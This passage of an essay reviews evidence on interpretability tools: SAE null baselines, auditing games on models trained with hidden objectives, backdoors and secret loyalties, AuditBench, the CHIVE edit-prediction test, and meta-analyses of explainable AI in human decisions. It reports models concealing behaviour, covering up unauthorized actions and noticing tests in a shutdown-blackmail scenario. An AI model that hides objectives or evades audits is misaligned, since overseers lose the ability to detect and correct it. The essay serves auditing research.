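*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE instead. One baseline froze the decoder's feature directions at random values, and another did the same with the encoder's weights. A milder baseline let training change the decoder's directions, but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or above.

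The mild baseline came close to ordinary SAEs. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, with one common type of SAE, its descriptions had an average accuracy of 0.88, against 0.90 for full training. With another type, it explained 79% of the variance in the activations, against 85%. But a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees from where it started. A direction that starts at right angles to a concept can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Because this baseline can still learn a lot, it isn't a very good stand-in for an SAE that has learned nothing.

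The fully frozen versions are fairer, and they gave mixed results. They explained only about 60% of the variance. But with random directions in the decoder, the single best feature for a concept such as sentiment still identified it with 70% accuracy, the same as in the ordinary SAE. Guessing would give 50%. An SAE with 73,728 features will contain some that match a concept by luck, so testing the best one is a weak test of whether the SAE's features match the model's own concepts.

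Korznikov and colleagues also tested edits, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The ordinary SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74, and the one with random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. Random directions achieved roughly a third to a half of the ordinary SAE's gain over that baseline, so the test does separate the two even though the raw scores look close.

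An experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss because the correct concepts were known. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 made-up concepts, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of features. When some concepts were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts, nearly all of them common, and the best recovered 43%. Rare concepts are often the ones that matter in a safety audit, and the 71% reconstruction score did not show that most of them were missing.

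### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the fish's brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. A scanner measures thousands of spots, and each has a small chance of matching by accident. If it measured 10,000 spots and each had a 5% chance, about 500 would match by accident. Researchers can prevent this by requiring stronger evidence for each spot when they test many of them, but many studies at the time skipped that step.

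*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem and a deeper one. To reproduce the original mistake, the paper randomised all the weights of BERT, an older language model, and recorded its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, though correcting for the number of comparisons would probably remove these correlations. But a probe trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance. This is unlikely to be an accident, because random weights preserve much of the information about which words a sentence contains, and a review that contains "awful" is usually negative.

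The right baseline for the probe is therefore its accuracy on a random network, not chance. Suppose the probe gets 75% right on the trained model, 70% on a random one and 50% by guessing (invented figures). Training then accounts for 5 points of the result, not 25. To check whether those 5 points are luck, a researcher can repeat the analysis on 20 random networks. If training made no difference, the chance of the trained model beating all 20 would be 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

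Random weights are only one possible null model. Researchers could also randomise a single block of layers to test whether that block's training matters, or use a half-trained copy to test whether the finding depends on later training. Many of these checks need no retraining, so they take little compute even for large models.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

The paper's main proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher chooses which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its mistakes. Its error is then

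L(e) = average over questions q of D(model's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where e is the explanation and D measures the gap between the two answers. The bank's surrogate rule fits this definition. If the questions are how the bank would decide on ordinary applications, and each wrong answer counts as 1, a rule with 95% fidelity has an error of 0.05.

But a rule based on postcode might have the same error, because postcode and income are correlated. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable, meaning that the data don't determine a single answer. As with the neuron that could stand for doctors or for men, we can't decide between the two rules by collecting more data of the same kind.

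Experiments on a model's internals can support conflicting explanations. In an invented network, neurons A and B are both active when an applicant has high debt, and the model refuses the applicant if either one is active. One researcher removes everything except A, sees that the model still refuses the same applicants, and reports a circuit that runs through A. Another does the same with B. A third switches off A alone, sees no change, and concludes that A doesn't matter. Each experimental result is correct, and preferring simpler explanations doesn't help in choosing between the first two circuits, because they are the same size. The researchers would have to switch off A and B together, as well as separately, to discover that either is enough.

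OpenAI's test of the quotation-mark circuit would have caught this mistake because it included removing the circuit. With A removed, B would still have done the job.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) searched small toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. Many circuits remained even after they kept only the faithful ones that could not be made smaller. They also found explanations for random networks. Exhaustive searches are possible only in very small networks. In a large one, a method usually returns a single circuit, and the reader cannot tell how many others would have fitted equally well.

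The paper therefore recommends that researchers report all the explanations that pass their tests, or at least how much the result varies when they change the data or the settings. This should also suit researchers who object that a network runs one particular algorithm and that their job is to find it, because they too need evidence that rules out the alternatives.

### Contradictory explanations of the same DNA

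Biologists use explanation methods to learn about DNA as well as about models, and a wrong explanation can waste months of laboratory work. *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers in the field. According to the extracted data, 86% of the papers used only one explanation method, nearly half judged the results by eye, and fewer than 3% tested them in the laboratory. A manual check of 100 papers agreed with 98% of the model's answers.

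They then compared five methods, including LIME, on three models that predict whether a certain protein will bind to a stretch of DNA. Each method scored every position in the DNA by its importance to the prediction. The two methods that agreed most had a rank correlation of only 0.37, and one pair had a correlation of about zero. These correlations somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because most positions may not matter, in which case their order is mostly noise.

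A comparison of each method's 20 most important positions avoids that problem. Zhou, Huang and Li divided the number of positions that two methods shared by the number that either had chosen. The closest pair scored 0.494, which means that the two methods shared about 13 of their 20 positions, since 13/27 is 0.48. The paper concludes from this score that the methods agreed on fewer than half of the positions, which overstates the disagreement. The other pairs agreed less. A biologist who used one method would still get a noticeably different list from a colleague who used another.

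For over 88,000 sequences, the researchers also knew where the protein binds. All the methods did reasonably well for CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive binding site. The typical overlap between the highlighted region and the true site was more than half. For SP1 and TBP, the overlap was close to zero for most sequences. These two proteins bind in regions with an unusual mix of DNA letters, and a model could predict binding from that mix alone.

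That makes the failure hard to interpret. If the model ignores the binding site and relies on the general mix of letters, an explanation that highlights the site would be plausible but unfaithful. An explanation that misses the site might even be correct, just as LIME was right to highlight "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier. Zhou, Huang and Li tested faithfulness separately by masking the positions that each method ranked highest. For SP1 and TBP, the predictions hardly changed, whichever method ranked the positions. They take this as evidence that no method found what the model was using. It could also mean that the signal is spread over so many positions that enough remains after the top ones are masked, much as neuron B takes over when a researcher removes neuron A.

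The benchmark is strong evidence against relying on one method and a few good examples, since such examples were easy to find even for proteins where the methods usually failed. It is weaker evidence about which method to trust. Zhou, Huang and Li recommend using at least three different kinds of methods, comparing them with random scores and with shuffled DNA, and stopping if the methods strongly disagree or do no better than random. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is less informative because several methods can share a weakness.

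### Useful despite a failed test

People who work with SAEs can reply that a failed null test may only show that the metric is bad. Korznikov and colleagues similarly describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. I think this reply is correct but incomplete. The house-number feature existed even though the average description score did not distinguish it from a "Stark" feature.

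The reply needs support from another result, one where the random version does clearly worse. High entropy alone is not enough, because features in the control also had high entropy and their descriptions were useless. Features that are active on many different words and still fit their descriptions are more convincing, and Heap and colleagues found such features only in trained models.

Interventions can be even better evidence. When Anthropic's researchers replaced Texas features with California features, the model's output changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". An untrained model can't name capitals, so it can't serve as the null model here. The researchers could instead repeat the swap in the trained model with random directions of the same size, or with features from a frozen SAE. If those also produced "Sacramento", the experiment would be poor evidence that the SAE had found the model's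 concept of California.

Testing whether a feature is useful in practice requires a similar comparison. A feature for "Stark" would help someone find every mention of Stark in a collection of documents, whether or not the model had been trained, but so would a text search. An auditor who uses SAE features to find a hidden behaviour should therefore check whether she would also have found it with a frozen SAE or by reading the model's outputs.

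## Whether the tools help an investigator find or predict behaviour

An explanation tool can pass every null-model test and still give an auditor nothing she couldn't have learned by chatting with the model. Since 2025, several research teams have checked for this by comparing the tools with simpler methods on specific tasks. The easiest tasks involve a concept that someone has already named, such as a harmful request. In harder ones, an investigator has to discover what is odd about a model or predict how changing the prompt would change its behaviour.

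### Working with a concept that someone has named

Suppose a company wants to catch harmful requests to its chatbot. The cheap method is a linear probe. Engineers collect requests that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, record the model's activations x for each one, and fit

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here p is the estimated probability that a request is harmful, w and b are fitted to the training examples, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An SAE-based probe uses the same formula with a few SAE features in place of x. Because an SAE never rebuilds the activations perfectly, those features leave out some of the information in x. Researchers hoped the features would make up for this loss by working better on unfamiliar requests. A plain probe might pick up quirks of its training examples, such as their phrasing, while a feature for dangerous requests should be active whatever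 the wording.

In March 2025, János Kramár and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported the opposite in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. The plain probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. A single SAE feature did much worse. A probe on about 20 features fitted the training examples well but did clearly worse than the plain probe on the unfamiliar prompts, where the features were supposed to help. The team thought its SAEs might lack features for conversations, so it trained new ones on chat data, which closed about half of the gap.

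The plain probe left almost no room for improvement, so SAEs could not have shown a large gain on this task, but that doesn't explain why they did worse. The result contributed to Google DeepMind's change of strategy.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found much the same across many more concepts in *AxBench*, a benchmark they ran on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. For detecting a concept, one of the best methods was also one of the simplest. It takes the average activations for texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average for texts that don't:

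v = mean(x with concept) − mean(x without concept)

A new text scores highly if its activations point in the direction of v. SAE features were not competitive.

The benchmark also tested steering, which means making a model's answers express a concept. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept (c), followed the user's instruction (i) and read as fluent text (f). The overall score is

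3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

and counts as 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. An answer that raves about the Golden Gate Bridge and ignores the user's question about tax gets 0. By this measure, simply asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, fine-tuning came second, and SAEs again did poorly.

The comparison wasn't entirely fair to SAEs, because the other methods could learn from examples written for each concept. But Wu and colleagues took the concepts from the labels of SAE features, which should have helped SAEs. A label usually describes the texts that activate a feature, and amplifying the feature may have a different effect. For example, the automated description of the neuron that adds "John" to a model's output didn't include the name. Some of the failure may therefore be due to bad labels. Still, someone who wanted to detect or steer a known concept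 would have done better with the simple methods.

Those methods work only once someone has named the concept. The better argument for SAEs is that they find things nobody thought to look for. To test that, researchers need to give investigators something to find.

### A hidden objective and four teams

In an auditing game, researchers train a behaviour into a model, and an investigator has to find it without being told what it is. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. A reward model is a program that grades a model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues invented flaws for these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and the trained model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong.

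Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to the weights and the training data, and all three found it. Their methods included SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

The result was encouraging because it showed that people could find a hidden objective with existing methods, but it is weaker evidence for SAEs in particular. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, which included texts that described the flaws. A team with that data could have learned a great deal by searching those texts, without examining any activations. One model and four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed.

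### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools one at a time in *AuditBench* by replacing the human teams with an AI agent that could repeat the search thousands of times. They trained 56 copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, made-up citations, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They trained half on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and half on documents that described it. They also trained every copy, by one of two methods, not to admit the behaviour. Each behaviour appears in four copies, one for each combination of methods.

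The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Allowing ten guesses makes the test fairly lenient. The investigator examined each target model 16 times with each configuration, for a total of 896 investigations per configuration.

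| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Unusual ways of prompting, with prompts by the agent | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same ways of prompting, with many prompts by a helper model | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The agent often succeeded with chat alone because some behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appeared in ordinary answers. The most successful tool had the target continue pieces of text outside the usual chat format. It beat chat only when a helper model wrote a varied batch of these pieces, ran them all and returned the results. When the agent wrote the pieces itself, the tool did no better than chat. The tool was not especially simple, since it included a second language model, but its output was the target's own writing, which the agent could read without relying on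 anyone's labels.

The agent also tried five tools that use the target's activations: SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against admitting the behaviour, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on demonstrations, the rate stayed at about 34%. Activation oracles and one kind of steering did best, each beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

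Honesty steering lowered the agent's success rate by 13 percentage points. The tool adds a steering vector for honesty to the target's activations to try to make the target more candid. The agent saw the steered answer next to the normal one and could have ignored it, so the drop shows that extra evidence can do harm if an investigator takes it seriously.

The averages depend heavily on how the researchers trained the models. The best tool found the behaviour in 86.6% of investigations of document-trained models with the milder training against admitting it, and in 82.6% with the stronger training. Its average over all models was 58.0%, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on demonstration-trained models. Sheshadri and colleagues describe its gains on those models as modest, and the gains largely disappeared when the models also had the stronger training. A benchmark of only document-trained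 models would have made auditing look much more successful.

The averages also hide that the better tool depends on the behaviour. With Petri's transcripts, the agent identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 with chat alone. For a behaviour concerning animal welfare, it succeeded in 37 of 64 with Petri, compared with 60 with chat. An auditor who chose one tool based on the overall rates would miss the tendency to defer more often than necessary, so it would make more sense to use both.

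### Why useful output did not always help

A full set of investigations is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues used a cheaper test on 12 of the models while developing the tools. A language model read a tool's output and judged whether it contained useful information about the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on tests of this kind but did not improve the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three main causes.

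In an invented example, a model is secretly loyal to one country, and the output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) includes a feature for that country. The agent investigating the model may underuse the SAE, consulting it once and then going back to chatting with the model. It may consult the SAE often but fail to pick out the country feature from a long list that also includes features for greetings, punctuation and polite refusals. Or it may notice the country feature but form the wrong hypothesis, guessing that the model was trained on a lot of text about geography.

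Each cause needs a different remedy. Better instructions might get the agent to use the tool more, and better filtering might remove some of the noise. Sheshadri and colleagues already filtered the SAE's output by keeping only places in a text where the active features shared a theme. The third cause is harder to fix within the tool, because the agent needs some idea of what a loyal model would do and how to check for it.

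A more capable agent might have done better with the same tools, so the results don't establish a limit on what SAEs can contribute. They do show that testing only a tool's output can overestimate its value. The agent is part of the explanation system, just as the loan officer is part of any system that explains loan refusals to a bank. An accurate explanation won't improve decisions if the person or agent who receives it can't use it.

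### A mistake that nobody planted

In August 2026, *Would this change your answer?* tested three tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. Its researchers had reason to hope the tools would do well, because they include the lead developer of activation oracles and two of the three people who led the work on natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into paragraphs.

One case began with a request to explain an animation script. The script contained a function for choosing random whole numbers, randomNum(max, min), which computes

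floor(random × max) + min

Here random is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and floor rounds down. randomNum(10, 2) multiplies random by 10, which gives a number from 0 to just under 10. Rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives 2 to 11. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the range as 2 to 9.

A person skimming the script could easily make the same mistake, since a minimum of 2 and a maximum of 10 suggest a range that starts at 2 and stops before 10. To test whether the names caused the mistake, an AI investigator changed max and min to a and b, which leaves the calculation the same. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers to the original prompt, but in only 1 of 30 with the new names. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered it, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. The choice of names is a convincing explanation of the mistake, and the investigator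 found it without looking at Gemma's activations.

The CHIVE method (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) collects 30 answers to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. A language model picks out unexpected behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments on it, each with an edited prompt. An independent judge model then scores how well the results support its explanation of the behaviour. An investigation costs about $1 to $2. In one case, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the request contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the investigator changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the story remained a comedy.

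The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction test. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original prompt and answer and a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. It estimates the probability that the claim is true. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. For example, renaming max and min lowered the rate from 87% to 3%, so the claim about that edit is true. The false claims come from edits that the investigator thought worth trying, so the predictor can't do well just by rejecting absurd ones.

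The baseline predictor had only this text. Each of the others could also use one tool up to five times. An activation oracle answered questions about a chosen part of the text. A natural language autoencoder described the activations at up to 32 places in the text, and an SAE listed the 15 most active features and their labels at up to 32 places.

None of the tools improved predictions, either for Gemma or for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. The researchers then had Claude Fable 5 spend a night tuning the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help either. A lack of effort to make the tools work is therefore unlikely to explain the negative result.

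The tools affected the predictor's answers, but the gains and losses cancelled out. Sometimes a tool revealed a memorised association that helped, and at other times its output left out the relevant information or was misleading. The outputs almost always mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but rarely a causal link between them. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions included an explicit link for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit changed the behaviour.

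In a hypothetical output for the random-number case, a tool reports activations related to minimum and maximum values and to a range ending at 9. The predictor already has both in the transcript. It needs evidence of whether the first led to the second, which a list of what is active at each word doesn't provide.

### What the prediction test leaves out

The researchers let the predictor read activations but not change them, which is the most important limit on their result. This excluded tools such as steering or swapping activations between prompts. The correct answer is the outcome of an intervention, so a predictor that could intervene might come close to running the experiment instead of predicting it. The restriction is sensible for a prediction test, but it rules out experiments like the Texas-to-California swap, which gave attribution graphs their best support. The negative result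 therefore applies to three tools for reading activations, not to interpretability in general.

The prediction task is also artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, because anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see what happens. They use the task as a proxy for whether a tool reveals the causes of behaviour.

The way CHIVE finds its questions may also favour the baseline. Its investigator works with prompts and answers, so it mostly tests causes that a careful reader of the text would think of. If an answer depended on something nobody would suspect from the prompt, the investigator would probably not have tried the relevant edit, and the cause would not have become a question. Advocates of elaborate tools expect the biggest gains in those cases.

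The researchers also used the outcomes of CHIVE's experiments to train models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. After training, the models did substantially better on new investigations, including some with prompts from a different source. They also improved at a separate task, judging whether a hint in the prompt had changed their answer. These results compare the models with themselves before training, so they don't show that the trained models would outperform Opus 4.8. But they do suggest that the effects of edits follow patterns a model can learn, even though the three tools didn't help the predictor anticipate them.

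### Where looking inside did help

Other experiments have found that the tools help, mostly with planted behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues got some of their good results for activation oracles on models with a secret, such as a word that the model would give clues to but not output. The question in that test was fairly narrow because the researchers knew to ask about a secret word. In AuditBench, the agent had to work out what kind of behaviour to look for, and the oracles helped much less.

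Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a more demanding test of natural language autoencoders, in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with the tool did better than the baselines, and they could succeed without the model's training data, which all three winning teams in the 2025 game had. This test gives better evidence than the 2025 game that looking inside a model helps, because searching the training data can't explain the agents' success.

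A trained second model may not be necessary. In the second part of their work on neurons, published in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose individual neurons by the texts that activate them and by what they add to a model's output. These neurons were generally better at detecting harmful text than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This fits the earlier result from Google DeepMind. A company that has labelled examples should train a probe, but neurons may be the best option for one that doesn't.

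The neurons did better at steering, performing about as well as trained methods, whereas SAE features had steered poorly in AxBench. The difference may be partly because Shone and Dunlap considered each neuron's output when choosing it.

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to audit models with planted behaviour. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, looking for the ones behind the new behaviour. Some of their models had backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. A third group showed subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that seems unrelated to that trait. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

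Comparing a model with a copy from before its fine-tuning is useful for finding a backdoor, because an auditor who only chats with the model may never use the trigger. The company that trained the model will usually have the earlier copy, but a regulator or an outside auditor may not.

The post also covers models that developers have trained to forget hazardous knowledge. A low score on a test of the subject doesn't establish whether the knowledge is gone or is still there but missing from the model's answers. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer needs to know which has happened before releasing the weights, because other people may be able to recover hidden knowledge.

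### Planted and natural behaviour

CHIVE notes that the tools it tested had all helped in earlier auditing games, but that it is unclear whether such gains carry over to natural behaviour. Planted behaviour may be easier to find because researchers plant it with a short round of training on one subject, which can leave strong traces in the model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which simple interpretability techniques revealed the training text of some document-trained models. A tool might pick up such traces even when the model is discussing something else. Gemma's mistake with randomNum presumably developed over its whole training, along with everything else it learned about code, so there may be no similar trace to find.

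AuditBench's results support this explanation. The researchers planted the same 14 behaviours whether they trained models on documents or on demonstrations, but success rates differed greatly between the two groups of models. If the training method matters that much for planted behaviours, we can't assume that results from them apply to behaviours nobody planted.

But the tests also require different information. In an auditing game, the investigator doesn't know the subject of the hidden behaviour, so a tool that keeps producing words about AI regulation gives her a valuable lead, even if it doesn't explain how the behaviour works. In CHIVE's test, the predictor already knows the behaviour and the suspected cause and needs to find out whether one caused the other, so the same kind of output adds little.

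A case from Anthropic's safety testing helps separate these explanations, because it involves natural behaviour but concerns what a model represents rather than what caused its answer. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a scenario in which Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model declined to blackmail him and gave an ethical reason, without mentioning that the situation might be a test. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations included "safety evaluation context". In ten of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated awareness of a test more than 5% of the time, while the model itself hardly ever mentioned it in most of them.

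An auditor can't get this kind of information by reading the answers. It is also hard to check, because nobody planted the awareness and there is no known right answer. The scenario is contrived, so a description might mention a test only because the text resembles one, and natural language autoencoders do produce false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated their audit findings with independent methods, which makes the findings more credible. But the descriptions don't establish that suspecting a test caused the model to refuse.

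The case suggests that whether the tools help depends on the question asked as well as on the origin of the behaviour. One case can't establish this, and the experiments also differ in other ways. AuditBench used a small model as its investigator, while CHIVE used a much stronger one that may have needed less help with the text. A better comparison would use the same predictor and the same kind of claim for both planted and natural behaviour.

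Whether the tools help matters more now that companies have to investigate real incidents. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved much of its effort to such incidents, including cyber exploits against real systems and models' attempts to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. He also reports growing concern that the simplest baseline, reading what a model writes, will become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

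CHIVE's experiments also suggest that the tools could help decide what to test in such an investigation. Someone studying an incident can often rerun it with an edited prompt, but she has to choose which edits to try. A tool that suggested one possibility she hadn't considered could save her a lot of searching, even if most of its other suggestions were wrong, because she could test each one. CHIVE's prediction test didn't measure this benefit, because the predictor was given the proposed cause.

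## Whether explanations help people make better decisions

Loan officers and doctors who use an AI usually see its recommendation before they decide a case. Designers add an explanation in the hope that it will help these users tell good recommendations from bad ones. To test this, an experiment has to compare people who see the AI's recommendation and an explanation with people who see only the recommendation.

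Comparing them with people who had no AI at all can create a benefit out of nothing. Suppose our bank tests its loan officers on 200 old loans whose outcomes it knows, and gets these results (the figures are invented):

| Who decides | Correct decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Officers alone | 140 |
| Officers with the model's answer | 164 |
| Officers with the model's answer and an explanation | 165 |
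| The model alone | 170 |

The bank could truthfully report that officers with "explainable AI" made 25 more correct decisions than officers without it, although the model's answer accounted for 24 of them and the explanation for one. The last row shows that the bank would have done better still by using the model alone.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with the first three of these groups. Participants chose between two possible answers about real cases, such as whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The AI's answers tended to help them, but adding explanations in the form of short decision rules brought no further improvement.

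### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Since the experiments use different tasks and scales, researchers first convert each result to a standardised difference:

g = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. In one experiment on judging beer reviews, described below, it was about 5 percentage points for people who saw the AI's answer. An effect of 0.09 standard deviations would then equal about 0.45 percentage points, or roughly a quarter of one review in a set of 50.

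*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), the first meta-analysis of this question, found usable data in nine of 393 articles. AI with explanations improved performance by 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.79) compared with no help, and by 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) compared with the AI's answer alone. The second comparison included only 999 observations, too few to rule out either a modest benefit or slight harm. Schemmer and colleagues also counted a displayed confidence score as an explanation in some experiments, although a statement that the AI is 80% sure gives no reason for its answer.

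*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) tripled the number of articles to 27, reporting 33 studies. People given AI with explanations again did much better than people with no help, with an effect of 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76). They did only slightly better than people given the AI's answer alone, with an effect of 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). That comparison had 7,706 participants, which made the interval much narrower. So explanations seem to help a little on average, but nearly all of the large gain over unaided people comes from the AI's answer.

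Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting distorted its result. For example, some studies didn't explain how they assigned people to groups, and others dropped participants after assigning them. The effect was 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) in the 17 low-risk studies, which is compatible with no benefit. It was 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.25) in the 12 studies with a medium risk and 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) in the four with a high risk. Haag calls the medium-risk result statistically significant, but its published interval includes zero, so one of the two must be wrong. Without the four high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and its interval just includes zero.

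Four studies are weak evidence for a claim about study quality, and they may have differed from the others in their tasks as well as their flaws. In the comparison with unaided people, the studies with a low risk of bias found the larger effect. Still, the 17 careful studies deserve the most weight on the question of what explanations add, and they found very little effect.

The type of explanation didn't account for the differences between studies. Feature attributions, such as LIME's weighted lists, had an effect of 0.11, explanations that show similar cases 0.07, and counterfactuals −0.02, but the intervals overlap too much to rank them. Haag suspects that the fit between an explanation and the task matters more than its type. A counterfactual might help someone explore what a model would do in other cases, but only slow down someone who has to sort cases quickly.

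In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined the question raised by the last row of the bank's table. Using 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, they compared each combination of person and AI with whichever of the two did better alone. The combinations did worse by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39), though they beat unaided people by 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. This is less direct evidence than Haag's, because the experiments with explanations also differed in other ways from those without.

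Performance did depend on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One research team used the same design and an equally accurate AI on several tasks. In sorting pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Designers hope explanations will give this judgement to people who lack it, but on average they don't seem to.

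### More agreement, whether the AI is right or wrong

A large experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, shows why the average gain is so small. They noticed that earlier studies had mostly used an AI that was far more accurate than the participants. They list eight such studies in which explanations seemed to help, and in each one the AI would have done better without the person. On one task with deceptive reviews, people scored 51% alone, the AI 87%, and the team 75%. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people follow it will raise their score, even if it doesn't help them tell when the AI is wrong.

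Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two of the tasks, participants decided whether each of 50 reviews was positive or negative. One task used beer reviews and the other used book reviews, and the AI classified 84% of them correctly. The third task used 20 logic questions from preparation material for the American law school admission test, and the AI got 65% right. Participants earned a bonus for every correct answer. On the reviews, they earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

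Some participants worked alone. As the baseline, others saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw one of several kinds of explanation. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. One version highlighted only words that supported the AI's answer, and another also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer. For the logic questions, no program could produce reasonable explanations, so one of the researchers wrote them, drawing on the preparation book.

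On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, better than either alone. People who also saw highlights explaining the AI's answer scored 88%, a difference small enough to be chance. Explanations didn't significantly improve scores on the other two tasks either.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they made the AI more persuasive in both cases. Explanations can encourage overreliance, which means accepting an AI's wrong answers, because a person can find some evidence for almost any answer. For example, a negative beer review may open with a sentence of praise. If the AI calls the review positive and highlights that sentence, a hurried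 reader may never get to the complaints at the end.

A breakdown for 100 reviews shows how the two effects can cancel out. The totals of 89 and 88 match the experiment, but the split is invented:

| | AI right (84 reviews) | AI wrong (16 reviews) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | 80 | 9 | 89 |
| With an explanation | 82 | 6 | 88 |

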